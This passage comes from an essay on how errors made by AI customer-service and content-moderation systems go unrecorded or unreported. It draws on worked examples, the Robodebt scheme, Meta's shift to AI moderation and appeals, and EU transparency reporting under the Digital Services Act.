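Sainsbury's had a strong incentive to maintain confidence in Facewatch. It was using the system in seven stores at the time of Rajah's case. By July it was using it in 55 and planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). A software fault would have cast doubt on the system in all those stores, whereas a staff mistake would call for retraining at only one. Nobody outside the company knows whether this influenced its statements, but any company expanding a system like this has the same incentive.

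In the longer term, a company that blames its staff has less reason to improve its system. Awad and colleagues point to car safety. Before the 1960s, American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to people in their cars because courts blamed drivers for crashes. Manufacturers improved their designs only after new laws required cars to protect people in a crash. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be similarly lenient with the makers of automated cars when a human driver has also made a mistake.

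Workers may respond to blame by protecting themselves. Awad and colleagues suggest that drivers might learn not to correct a machine that has wrongly taken over, so that the machine takes the blame for a crash. Their first study gives a rough measure of this temptation. A person who wrongly overrode a correct machine got about 85 points of blame, and a person who failed to correct a mistaken machine got about 76. Someone who cared only about blame would therefore override the machine once the chance that it was wrong exceeded 53% (85/(85 + 76) = 0.53). That is close to the 50% threshold that good judgment would recommend if both mistakes do equal harm.

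An employer can easily distort this balance. If it doubles the penalty for wrongly overriding the software, for instance by treating it as a breach of procedure, the threshold rises to 69%. A support agent who is 60% sure that the AI system's refund decision is wrong would do better to let it stand. The customer loses money, and the agent's doubts go unrecorded.

Other workers protect themselves by breaking the rules, as some of the ride-pooling drivers did to avoid complaints. Sohn and colleagues point out that the system's log may record the deviation but not the reason for it, so the driver can appear to have caused a problem that began with the software's schedule. Next time, a cautious driver might follow the route exactly, even if the passenger complains.

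Blame can also make workers less honest with customers. The Air Canada employee who admitted the chatbot's mistake by email gave Moffatt evidence against the airline, and told him that the airline had noted the problem so that it could fix it. An employee who expected a reprimand for this could have sent Moffatt the link to the correct policy without admitting the mistake.

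## How errors are recorded and how they go missing

An Air Canada employee told Moffatt that the airline had noted the chatbot's mistake. Several things had to happen before the people who maintained the chatbot could hear about it. Moffatt first had to notice that the chatbot's answer was wrong, and did so only because the airline refused the refund. Moffatt then had to complain and reach an employee who recognized that the chatbot was at fault. Finally, somebody had to record the problem as a chatbot error and pass it on to the maintainers.

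### The reporting chain as a formula

The number of errors reported to the people who run a system, *R*, is the number of errors the system makes, *N*, multiplied by the chance of getting through each step:

*R = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅*

Each *p* is the chance that a step happens, given that all the earlier ones did. The table follows 10,000 errors through the chain, using invented probabilities because companies rarely publish real ones.

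| Step | Chance | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system makes an error | | 10,000 |
| The customer notices | 0.4 | 4,000 |
| The customer complains and reaches a worker | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| The worker sees that the AI system was at fault | 0.9 | 1,800 |
| The worker records it under a category for AI errors | 0.3 | 540 |
| Someone passes it to the people who run the system | 0.2 | 108 |

About 1% of the errors reach someone who can fix their cause. Another 432 are in a file that nobody forwards, and the remaining 9,460 are silent errors.

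Suppose the company now makes its phone number harder to find, and the chance of complaining and reaching a worker falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Reports drop to 54, and a chart for the board shows half as many errors, although the AI system makes as many as before. If the system also gets worse and makes 15,000 errors, reports rise only to 81, still below their original level. If the company instead adds a clearly labeled category for AI errors, raising the chance of recording them from 0.3 to 0.9, reports triple to 324. A manager who judges the AI team by reported errors would then penalize it for better recording.

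Complaints can misrepresent the kinds of errors a system makes as much as the number. Few customers complain about a refund that is $20 too high. If half of the system's refund errors favor the customer, almost all the complaints will still be about refunds that were too low. A company that adjusts the system only in response to complaints would make its refunds steadily larger and never learn about the overpayments.

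### Customers who give up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Managers who lose customers learn that something is wrong, but managers who receive complaints also learn what it is. Hirschman thought loyal customers were more likely to complain before leaving. He also worried that where leaving is easy, the customers who care most about quality go first, and the company loses its most useful critics.

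When a chatbot fails a customer, the customer can phone the company, which then has a chance of hearing about the error, or drop the matter. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March, and only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. The true share could be very different, because people predict their own behavior poorly. In the same survey, 49% said they would have been willing to use a chatbot in their latest contact with a company, but only 7% had used one. Customers were also about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot. If the outside tool gives them a wrong refund deadline, the company has no record of the conversation to check.

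A chatbot's success rate can also rise because dissatisfied customers leave. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot that can answer 600 of them, a success rate of 60%. All 600 come back with similar questions, but only 27% of the other 400 do. The chatbot now answers 600 of 708 users, a success rate of 85%, although the software hasn't changed.

### When giving up counts as success

Companies that report a containment rate can even count these losses as progress, because a customer who closes the chat in frustration raises the rate as much as one whose problem is solved.

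Bain's *When AI Optimizes the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a customer named Rob, who had remotely wiped a lost phone, found it, and needed his carrier to reconnect it. To get help, he had to sign in with a code texted to the phone that wasn't working. The chatbot offered three options he had already tried. Rob eventually reached a human agent, who couldn't activate his service either. After two hours he went to a store, where a technician fixed the phone in under five minutes.

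According to Bain, the carrier judged its chatbot by its deflection rate, a measure similar to the containment rate. If Rob had given up at the sign-in screen, the carrier would probably have counted that as a success. The technician was best placed to see what had gone wrong, but worked in a different part of the business and had little reason to report a fault in the chatbot.

This is a single anecdote from a consultancy that sells advice on customer service. A drop in contacts with human agents isn't always a bad sign. Bain also describes Booking.com, where fewer customers needed a live agent while satisfaction rose and problems took less time to solve. To tell the two situations apart, a company has to find out what happened to its customers afterward. Counting retrials, as Alibaba did, catches customers who return with the same problem but misses those who give up.

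Even researchers seldom follow AI systems over time. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias et al., 2025) reviewed 84 papers on evaluating AI agents. Of these, 83% used technical measures such as accuracy, 30% measured people's experience, such as trust and ease of use, and only 5% measured anything over time. These figures are rough. The reported shares using technical measures were 96% for academic papers and 87% for industry papers, both above the overall 83%, which is possible only if some papers belong to neither group. Companies may also track more than they publish.

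*CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, resolved about 84.6% of its self-service messaging conversations "end to end" within the messaging channel. The bank did not define "resolved" when it gave the figure, and the definition matters. If one in ten of the customers it counted had given up, the true rate would be about 76%, and the share of failures would be about 24% instead of 15%. A customer who gives up on messaging and phones the next morning could count as a success in the messaging figures and as a new call in the phone figures.

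### A dispute over call numbers

The bank had already faced a dispute over such a count. In July 2025, it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot that sorted incoming calls. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Lee in *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were rising, managers were offering overtime, and team leaders were answering phones, according to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union says it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank refused to be open about call volumes.

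In August the bank reversed its decision. It apologized and let the 45 workers keep their jobs, move to another job in the bank, or leave with a payment. A spokesperson said the first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The union said managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for months.

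Both statements about the calls could be true. If calls rose by 5,000 a week for other reasons and the bot dealt with 2,000 of them, the staff still had 3,000 more to answer. But the claimed reduction was small. Tarre reports that the bank's contact center took about 50,000 calls a day, so 2,000 a week is less than 1%, whereas the 45 jobs were about 2% of the 2,400 contact center staff that Information Age reported. At seven minutes each, 2,000 calls take about 233 hours a week, which is the work of six full-time employees. Each call would have to last about 50 minutes to keep 45 people busy. Unless the bot also saved a lot of time on the calls that people still answered, the bank's own figure couldn't justify the cuts.

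This case is evidence that a human interface doesn't necessarily hide a system's failures. The people on the phones noticed something their managers had missed or discounted, and they were right about the jobs. But they got a hearing through a union, a tribunal and the press, support that many human agents lack, and they had their jobs to defend. Nobody has a comparable reason to pursue a single wrong answer from a chatbot.

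### Errors that workers fix and don't record

An agent who has just corrected a chatbot's mistake usually has another customer waiting. If the agent meets ten such mistakes in a shift and needs three minutes to report each one, the reports take half an hour, which has to come out of breaks or other customers' time. An employer that sets targets for average handling time penalizes the agent for the time spent reporting. Alibaba, which paid by volume alone for the standard chats, would have paid nothing for that time.

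Support agents also need a suitable category for the report, since they typically choose a reason for each contact from a list. If the list includes "billing" and "delivery" but no entry for a wrong answer from the AI system, a dispute over a refund that the chatbot promised is recorded as billing. Managers will then see a rise in billing disputes and may look for the cause in the invoices.

Sometimes the agent can't tell that the AI system was wrong. Tarre reports that Commonwealth Bank's new platform automatically summarizes a conversation for the specialist who takes over, which should spare customers from repeating themselves. But a summary could say that the customer asked about a refund deadline and leave out that the bot had given the wrong date. The specialist would then give the right date, the customer would be satisfied, and nobody would know there had been an error.

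Skilled workers can make this problem worse. Sohn and colleagues point out that when a ride-pooling driver calms a passenger, the effort leaves almost no trace. Passengers hold the driver answerable for the service, while the company's metrics, logs and job descriptions omit the work of explaining its decisions. As a result, the company can't learn where those decisions clash with what passengers expect.

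Workers could log every repair to keep errors from going missing, but Sohn and colleagues warn against turning this work into more metrics or surveillance. A driver who had to enter each apology into an app would have another task, and a manager might read a high number of apologies as a sign of a bad driver.

### Warnings that managers ignored

Even workers who have the time and means to report a problem may decide not to. In a 2000 article, the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken used the term organizational silence for situations in which many employees know about a problem but don't tell their superiors. They traced it to managers who fear negative feedback and believe they know best, and to organizations that make decisions centrally and have no formal way for employees to report bad news upward. Employees then learn from one another that speaking up is useless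 or dangerous.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how such silence develops and what can happen to people who speak up anyway. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*. It used data matching and arithmetic rather than AI, but it put frontline staff between the public and a computer's decisions.

The Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients had declared with their employers' annual reports to the tax office. If the two differed, the recipient had to explain the difference online. If the recipient didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the computer spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the report covered, usually without checking when the person had earned the money. Suppose someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and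 lived on benefits for the other half, and the employer's report covered the whole year. The computer would assign $500 of income to every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing, and the department could then demand repayment of benefits that had been correct.

The department had early evidence that the method didn't work. In a 2014 analysis, the debt calculated by averaging differed from the one staff calculated by hand in just over 95% of cases, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary of the Royal Commission's report on the scheme.

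Frontline staff noticed the errors too. Early in 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, took her concerns to her supervisor and a help desk for compliance staff, and later to her director. "We are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists," she wrote (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). In January 2017, the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, emailed all staff to assure them that the department had not changed how it calculated income and debts. Taylor wrote back that Campbell was being misled. Senior officials met with Taylor and told her they were considering her suggestions, according to The Canberra Times. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change, and the scheme continued for more than two years afterward.

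Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the Commission's account of another worker, who told a journalist in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the computer's results against evidence that the recipient or employer had already provided. The minister, Alan Tudge, dictated comments for the journalist less than 15 minutes after hearing of this, but none of them addressed the incorrect debts. The department publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect, although it had seen the need to introduce a manual check.

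Other employees stopped speaking up. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) quotes anonymous submissions to the Commission. One former employee said that managers had told staff to "shut up and just do our job". Another, worn out by conversations with people in debt, "stopped questioning decisions that I knew were wrong". Nobody can check these anonymous accounts individually, but a public service taskforce later reached a similar conclusion. According to SBS, it found that senior leaders who intimidated staff had created a culture in which employees felt unable to raise risks.

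Senior managers judged the scheme by reviews completed and money saved, and in 2016 their briefings to the minister left out the warnings that staff had given. External checks also failed. A tribunal overturned debts based on averaging, and in March 2017 it ruled in one case that the method was unlawful, but the department didn't appeal or change its practice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme that year. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, at first withheld from the Ombudsman its 2014 legal advice that had cast doubt on the method. It sent the advice within a week, but falsely assured the Ombudsman that the scheme's designers had taken its concerns into account.

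Many frontline staff reported Robodebt's errors instead of hiding them, and some of those reports reached the people in charge. The formula for *R* leaves out whether anyone acts on a report, and at Robodebt the chance of that was close to zero for years. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion, and in November 2020 it separately settled a class action. In 2024 an official inquiry found that Campbell had breached the public service's code of conduct 12 times, in part by responding inadequately to whistleblowers' complaints, according to The New Daily (2024). Australia's anti-corruption commission, NACC (2026), found that two of six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One of the two, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for the cabinet.

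Robodebt is an extreme case, and organizations that listen to their staff don't end up before a royal commission, so it can't show how often warnings fail. Welfare recipients also had no other provider (in Hirschman's terms, they had voice but no exit), so the department lost no customers by ignoring their complaints. A shop or a bank has a commercial reason to pay more attention. But some of the causes are ordinary. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and for managers to review and respond to it.

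### Searching every conversation

A company that uses AI can look for errors before anyone reports them, because it can keep the text of every conversation and have another model compare each answer with the refund policy. In most call centers, supervisors could listen to only a small share of phone calls, and a human agent who gave out a wrong deadline might leave no record of it. This is a good objection to the claim that AI systems with a human interface hide failures, since the part of the service that runs on software can be much easier to inspect than the human service it replaced.

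Suppose a million conversations contain 10,000 errors, and an automatic checker catches 80% of them but also flags 2% of the conversations without errors. It produces 27,800 alerts, of which 8,000 are real. Staff would have to sort through 19,800 false alarms, but they would find 74 times as many errors as the 108 that came through the reporting chain. If they read only a few hundred of the alerts, they could still learn which mistakes were most common. For a bank that handles two million conversations a month, this is probably the best tool available.

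But a transcript doesn't always reveal an error. When the shop's chat assistant refuses a refund for an empty parcel because the tracking record shows a normal delivery, its answer follows the policy, and a checker reading only the transcript can't tell whether the box was empty. A checker that relies on the same outdated policy page as the chatbot will approve the chatbot's wrong answers.

Transcripts also stop when the customer leaves, so they don't show who misses the real deadline three weeks later. The company could link transcripts to later calls, complaints and closed accounts, but this takes work, and a manager rewarded for a high containment rate has little reason to order it. A courier's apology at the door never enters a transcript, and people who avoid the chatbot don't appear in its logs.

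The company owns the logs, so regulators, journalists and customers can search them only if the company lets them or the law requires it. The Department of Human Services had each of its debts on file and had compared averaged debts with hand-calculated ones before the scheme began, but its leaders did not want to know whether the debts were correct.

### Errors that make the news

People outside a company mostly learn about its AI errors from the press, and the public databases that collect such errors also draw mostly on press reports. The OECD, an international organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports about AI and uses AI to sort them. An event counts as an incident if an AI system has caused harm, and as a hazard if the system plausibly could.

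One entry, the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), rests on five articles from the same day in June about Meta handing content moderation to AI. The software labeled one article an incident, three hazards, and one background information, and it labeled the whole entry a hazard. The journalists wrote about the same development in different ways, and the software varied in whether it treated biased moderation as a present harm or a future risk.

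A database built from press reports favors failures that journalists find interesting. Meimandi and colleagues' examples of retail failures include McDonald's drive-through system, which added 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order, and the delivery company DPD's chatbot, which swore at a customer and wrote a poem criticizing itself. Thousands of refunds that are each $15 too low make a duller story, although they might cost customers far more in total.

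Even if journalists picked up one in a hundred of the 108 reports in the invented example, the public would hear of about one error out of 10,000. A rise in a database's entries might therefore mean that AI systems are making more mistakes, or only that more reporters are covering AI. Such databases are useful for learning what kinds of failure are possible, but unreliable for estimating how common failures are or for comparing companies.

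Workers can help an error reach the press. The Centrelink employee who talked to a journalist in 2017 knew that staff couldn't check the computer's results, something a recipient with a single wrong debt had no way of knowing. A fully automated service has no frontline workers to tell a reporter this, so outsiders depend even more on what the company chooses to disclose.

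## Content moderation and what appeals reveal

Social media platforms operate almost without frontline workers. Programs judge most of what users post, and a person may see a case only after the user objects. Appeals are therefore the main way a platform learns of wrongful removals, much as a shop learns of its mistakes mainly from complaints to support agents. Appeals are also better documented than phone calls, since each one ends in a recorded decision to uphold or reverse the removal.

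### From detection to appeal

Suppose a father posts a photograph of his children on a beach. One program compares its digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. A classifier estimates how likely it is to break some other rule, such as a ban on nudity. Other users can report it. If the classifier is confident enough, the platform removes the photograph at once. If not, the photograph goes to a human reviewer or, increasingly, to a large language model.

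The father then receives a notice that names the rule, and he can usually appeal. A person, a program or both look at the photograph again, and the platform restores it if they find that it broke no rule. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that a platform reverses.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the body that Meta created to review its moderation independently, describes two routes to a permanent ban on Facebook and Instagram. A violation can add a strike to an account, which expires after a year, and Meta disables accounts that collect too many. But one violation is enough if Meta considers it egregious, as with child sexual exploitation or a credible threat of violence. Meta told the Board that it does not suspend Instagram accounts temporarily and only blocks them from broadcasting live for a while. If Meta wrongly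 finds an egregious violation, somebody can therefore immediately lose a business or twenty years of photographs.

### What Meta has handed to AI

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside contractors and more on advanced AI systems. The systems would take over repetitive reviews of graphic material and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as scams and drug sales. Accenture has supplied some of the human moderators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still design, train and evaluate the systems and keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against account bans and reports to the police.

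By June, language models had taken over about half of the requests for human review, and Meta planned to raise that to more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Financial Times got these figures from people familiar with the plans, and heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarizes its report. The sources said Meta mainly wanted to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denies this and says the models do better work. Some employees complained that the company was moving too fast, that the models blocked harmless posts, and that Meta had too few measures of how well they performed, criticisms Meta also rejects.

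According to heise, Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' decisions in earlier appeals. These decisions are useful examples because they include cases in which the first decision was wrong. But as people decide fewer appeals, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to train on when slang or the rules change.

According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), automated systems now decide essentially every item within their scope unless the law requires a person, and human effort has moved from deciding cases to measuring how well the machines decide them. All three authors work at Meta, though they write about moderation in general. TikTok is moving in the same direction, and *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that dismissed moderators are fighting back.

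Meta's case for the change rests on internal tests in which the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Even with both improvements, the models could wrongly remove more harmless posts than people do. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 posts break the rules. Human reviewers find 800 of them, miss 200, and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts, which makes 300 mistakes. A model that finds 10% more violations catches 880 and misses 120. If it makes 13% fewer mistakes in total, it makes 261, so 141 of them are wrongful removals, 41% more than the people made.

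If Meta counted only wrongful removals as mistakes, the model would make 87 of them and would be better in both respects. A Meta spokesman spoke of "fewer enforcement mistakes", which favors this reading. But the percentages are consistent with both readings, which have opposite consequences for the father with the beach photograph.

### The harm that automation spares moderators

EFF, a digital rights group that has warned about automated moderation for years, says the primary benefit of these systems is that they spare people from reviewing horrific material, often for little pay and with devastating effects on their mental health (EFF, 2026). Fewer wrongful removals would not make up for the harm to a moderator who spent years watching violent videos.

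How well automation protects moderators depends on which cases it leaves to them. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 posts a day, 100 of them disturbing, and an AI system takes over 900, including 60 of the disturbing ones. The team's exposure falls by 60%, but 40% of the posts left for the few remaining moderators are disturbing, up from 10%. Meta is keeping people to handle reports to the police, which probably include some of the worst material on its platforms. Fewer people would suffer, but those who remain might suffer more unless the company limits their hours or rotates them.

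Training the models also exposes people to such material, and EFF points out that the workers hired to do it face conditions much like the moderators'. A company that checks its AI system honestly will need people to look at some of what the system removes, although a sample of 1,000 posts exposes them to far less than a full caseload does.

EFF also lists harms to users. Automated systems have removed documentation of human rights abuses, and they tend to work less well in languages with little training data. Meta replies that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier review covered about 80 languages. These figures don't show how well the systems judge content in each language.

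### Bans that users could not take to a person

One night in March, Camille Hanson learned that Meta was about to delete the Facebook and Instagram accounts through which she and her husband taught English for a living. The couple work from Portugal and had almost a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that an automated system rejected her appeal a week later with the message "You cannot request another review of this decision."

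Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator, and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals.

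Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, and that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. If so, the cases are not evidence against the language models. But Meta did not address the appeals. Any tool will ban some innocent people, and appeals are meant to find them. Five accounts chosen by a newspaper also can't show how often either set of tools bans people wrongly.

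Similar reports have continued. In September, Jasmine Ault of Toronto told The Canadian Press that Meta had closed her Facebook and Instagram accounts without warning and that she could reach only AI chatbots. According to *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026), she lost 20 years of memories.

Meta began rolling out an AI support assistant across Facebook and Instagram in March. It typically replies in under five seconds and can help users see why Meta removed a post and how to appeal. Meta says most people who gave feedback reported a positive experience. But at launch, people who couldn't log in could use the assistant only in selected cases in the United States and Canada. The feedback must therefore have come mostly from people whose accounts still worked and who wanted to reset a password or change a setting.

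On June 4, the Oversight Board published its first decision on a permanent account ban. It upheld Meta's ban of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. However, the Board was seriously concerned that Meta had left the threats up until the journalist complained to employees she knew, and it noted that a user without such connections would have had no recourse. Meta made the opposite error with Rodney, whose accounts it wrongly banned, but both victims had to look for a person at Meta outside the official channels.

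More than 750 public comments on the case met the Board's terms, most of them from users who did not understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Some said Meta had denied their appeals within moments. Others said they had opened a new account and paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support agents, and still got no meaningful help. In one comment on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), a user in Algeria compared automated permanent bans to lifetime sentences. People who lost their accounts had the most reason to write, and the Board calls their experiences anecdotal, so the comments can't show how many bans are wrong.

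The Board concluded that an appeal is not effective if the platform reruns the decision through the same automated process with the same inputs. It wants users to be able to give written reasons and platforms to prioritize human review in edge cases. Because the case was a pilot, these are guiding principles rather than formal recommendations, which would have required Meta to respond. Meta welcomed the decision and pointed out that the Board had upheld the ban, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

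A second AI system that reads the user's explanation could be a real check, perhaps a better one than a tired contractor with thirty seconds per case. The Board's objection applies to repeating the first decision. Doing so would also make the statistics misleading, because a program that always reaches the same decision has an overturn rate of zero, which looks like perfect moderation.

### What an overturn rate can prove

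Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts in a month, users appeal 5,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 2,000. Assume for now that every review is correct. The overturn rate is 2,000/5,000, or 40%. This is the share of appealed removals that were wrong, though a headline might report it as the share of all removals.

The records support only the conclusion that the true error rate is between 2% and 97%. Of the 100,000 removals, at least 2,000 were wrong, and the 3,000 that the platform upheld were right. Nobody reviewed the other 95,000, so in principle all or none of them could be wrong. If all were wrong, the error rate would be (2,000 + 95,000)/100,000, or 97%.

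There is no reason to assume that the unappealed removals resemble the appealed ones, which would give 40%. A spammer will rarely bother to appeal the removal of an advertisement, while a father who knows that his photograph was harmless may well appeal. Other users with good cases give up, as many customers do with a chatbot.

A random sample avoids the problem, because the platform and not the user chooses which cases get a second look. Say reviewers check 1,000 removals picked at random and find that 60 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 6%, and the margin of error is

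*1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015*

or 1.5 percentage points. The platform probably made between 4,500 and 7,500 wrong removals, with 6,000 as the best estimate. Appeals corrected 2,000 of them, which leaves about 4,000 users with a wrongful removal who never appealed. The sample took a fifth as many reviews as the appeals did.

An overturn rate also depends heavily on how the platform runs its appeals. In each row of the next table, 6,000 of the platform's 100,000 removals are wrong, and only the appeals process differs.

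| Appeals process | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate | Wrong removals that the reversals reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appeal form | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% | 2% of all removals |
| Form that few users can find | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 0.6% |
| One-click appeal in the notice | 20,000 | 4,000 | 20% | 4% |
| The same program repeats its decision | 5,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The one-click appeal corrects the most mistakes, but its overturn rate is half that of the ordinary form, so the overturn rate alone is a poor measure of an appeals process. Regulators who praised low rates would favor the program that always upholds its own decisions, while praising high rates would favor the form that is hard to find.

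### A minimum from the platform's own records

Agarwal and colleagues start from the same asymmetry and show that the minimum can be useful by itself. The people who appeal aren't typical, which is the usual objection to appeals data, so appeals can't be used to estimate the error rate. The minimum still holds because every genuine reversal is one wrong removal.

Their test needs a target that the platform sets beforehand. Let *D* be the number of automated removals in some category and period, *R* the number of those that the platform later reversed, and *b* the share of errors it said it would tolerate. Some reversals are not real admissions of error, for instance when a reviewer restores a post out of goodwill, so let *ε* be the largest plausible share of such reversals. The platform has missed its target if

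*(1 − ε) × R / D > b*

Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform with a million removals, 47,000 reversals on appeal and a target of at most 3% errors. The reversals alone amount to 4.7% of removals, so the platform has missed its target unless more than about 36% of the reversals restored content that was correctly removed (1 − 0.03/0.047 ≈ 0.36). The platform can reach this conclusion before all the appeals are in, because later appeals can only add to the count. It would cross the 3% line after 30,000 reversals, about 64% of the eventual total.

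In the invented case of 2,000 reversals out of 100,000, a platform that had promised an error rate of at most 1% would have broken its promise. A platform that had promised at most 3% would pass the test, even though its error rate estimated from the random sample is about 6%. Agarwal and colleagues insist that passing means only "no contradiction detected", not that the moderation is good.

They also warn against combining the two methods by raising an alarm if reversals ever exceed 7,500, which is roughly the maximum number of wrongful removals the sample implies. If moderation gets worse, a sound sample will show that too, and the limit will rise along with the reversals. The alarm would therefore go off only if the sample or the count of reversals was faulty.

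The paper defines a wrong removal narrowly, as one that breaks the platform's own rules on the evidence available at the time. If Meta restored Rodney's accounts because it learned about the hackers, that would be new evidence, and the ban wouldn't count as an error, though Rodney would surely call it one. The method also misses any mistake that the first program, the appeal reviewer and the auditor all make, such as misreading a dialect word as a slur. Such shared mistakes are more likely when a company trains its AI system on the decisions of its own appeal reviewers.

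Appeals provide no information about harmful posts that stay up, because nobody appeals against those. The journalist's case was of this kind. To estimate how many violations a platform catches, Agarwal and colleagues use reports from other users. If a platform removes a million posts that break a rule and later confirms 140,000 reports of posts it had missed, it has found at most 1,000,000/1,140,000 of the violations, or about 88%. This limit holds only if the million includes every removal of that kind of content, whichever team or program made it.

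All of this is theoretical, with no results from Meta or anyone else. Its main practical weakness is that the platform controls nearly every input. The platform can lower *R* without correcting any mistakes by granting fewer appeals, or announce a target so loose that it is sure to meet it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this and want platforms to set the target and the definitions in advance and publish them.

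### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act already makes platforms publish some of these numbers. Article 15 requires them to describe their automated moderation and give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to break the accuracy figures down by official language, which should reveal whether a system that works in German fails in Maltese. Since July 2025, standard templates have also included fields for precision (the share of removals that were right), recall (the share of violating posts that the system removed), and how each was calculated.

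The Act does not define accuracy, however. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform may calculate it as the share of decisions that nobody overturned. The platform in the invented example would then report 98% accuracy, even though its random sample shows that only 94% of its removals were right. It could raise its reported accuracy by rejecting more appeals. The Act also does not require a target in advance, so Agarwal and colleagues' test cannot be applied.

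Article 20 gives users at least six months to contest a removal or a ban through the platform's own complaint system, and the platform must decide under the supervision of qualified staff, not solely by automated means. Hanson runs her business from Portugal, so this rule should have protected her. If a program alone rejected her appeal, Meta broke the rule. But "supervision" is a loose term. One employee who oversees a model that settles 10,000 complaints a day might meet the requirement without reading any of them, and users can't easily find out who, if anyone, looked at their case.

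European users contested roughly 165 million moderation decisions in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to European Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. Those nearly 50 million corrections substantially benefited users, whatever they imply about error rates. But the eight largest social media platforms alone recorded 630 million moderation actions in the second half of 2025, so users probably contested only a small minority of decisions.

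Users who lose an appeal can also go to an outside dispute body under Article 21. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Only determined users get that far, so the 52% can't be applied to all rejected appeals. But the reversals do show that the invented example was too generous in assuming that reviews are correct. If some of its 3,000 upheld removals were wrong, the true error rate could be higher than 97%, though the minimum would still be 2%.

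### What the audits of platform reports found

Under the Act, platforms send a short record of each moderation action to a public Transparency Database and publish periodic reports with totals. Since both describe the same actions, researchers can check one against the other.

Early checks found problems with platforms' disclosures. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) reports that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but marked no action as fully automated in the database. X also reported some automation in one of the two sources and none in the other. Platforms often gave only a vague reason for an action, such as a breach of their terms of service.

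In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) then analyzed 1.58 billion actions from eight months around the June 2024 European elections. They found no meaningful change in moderation around the vote. Either the platforms didn't adapt or the database was too crude to show that they had. The earlier problems with the data persisted.

The standard templates were supposed to help. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports that used them, which cover the second half of 2025. The table shows the precision and recall that each platform reported. It also gives two counts of the actions each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, one from the database and one from the platform's report.

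| Platform | Precision | Recall | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the report (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | 183.9 | 171.8 |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| Pinterest | 96% | 93% | 168.6 | 184.3 |
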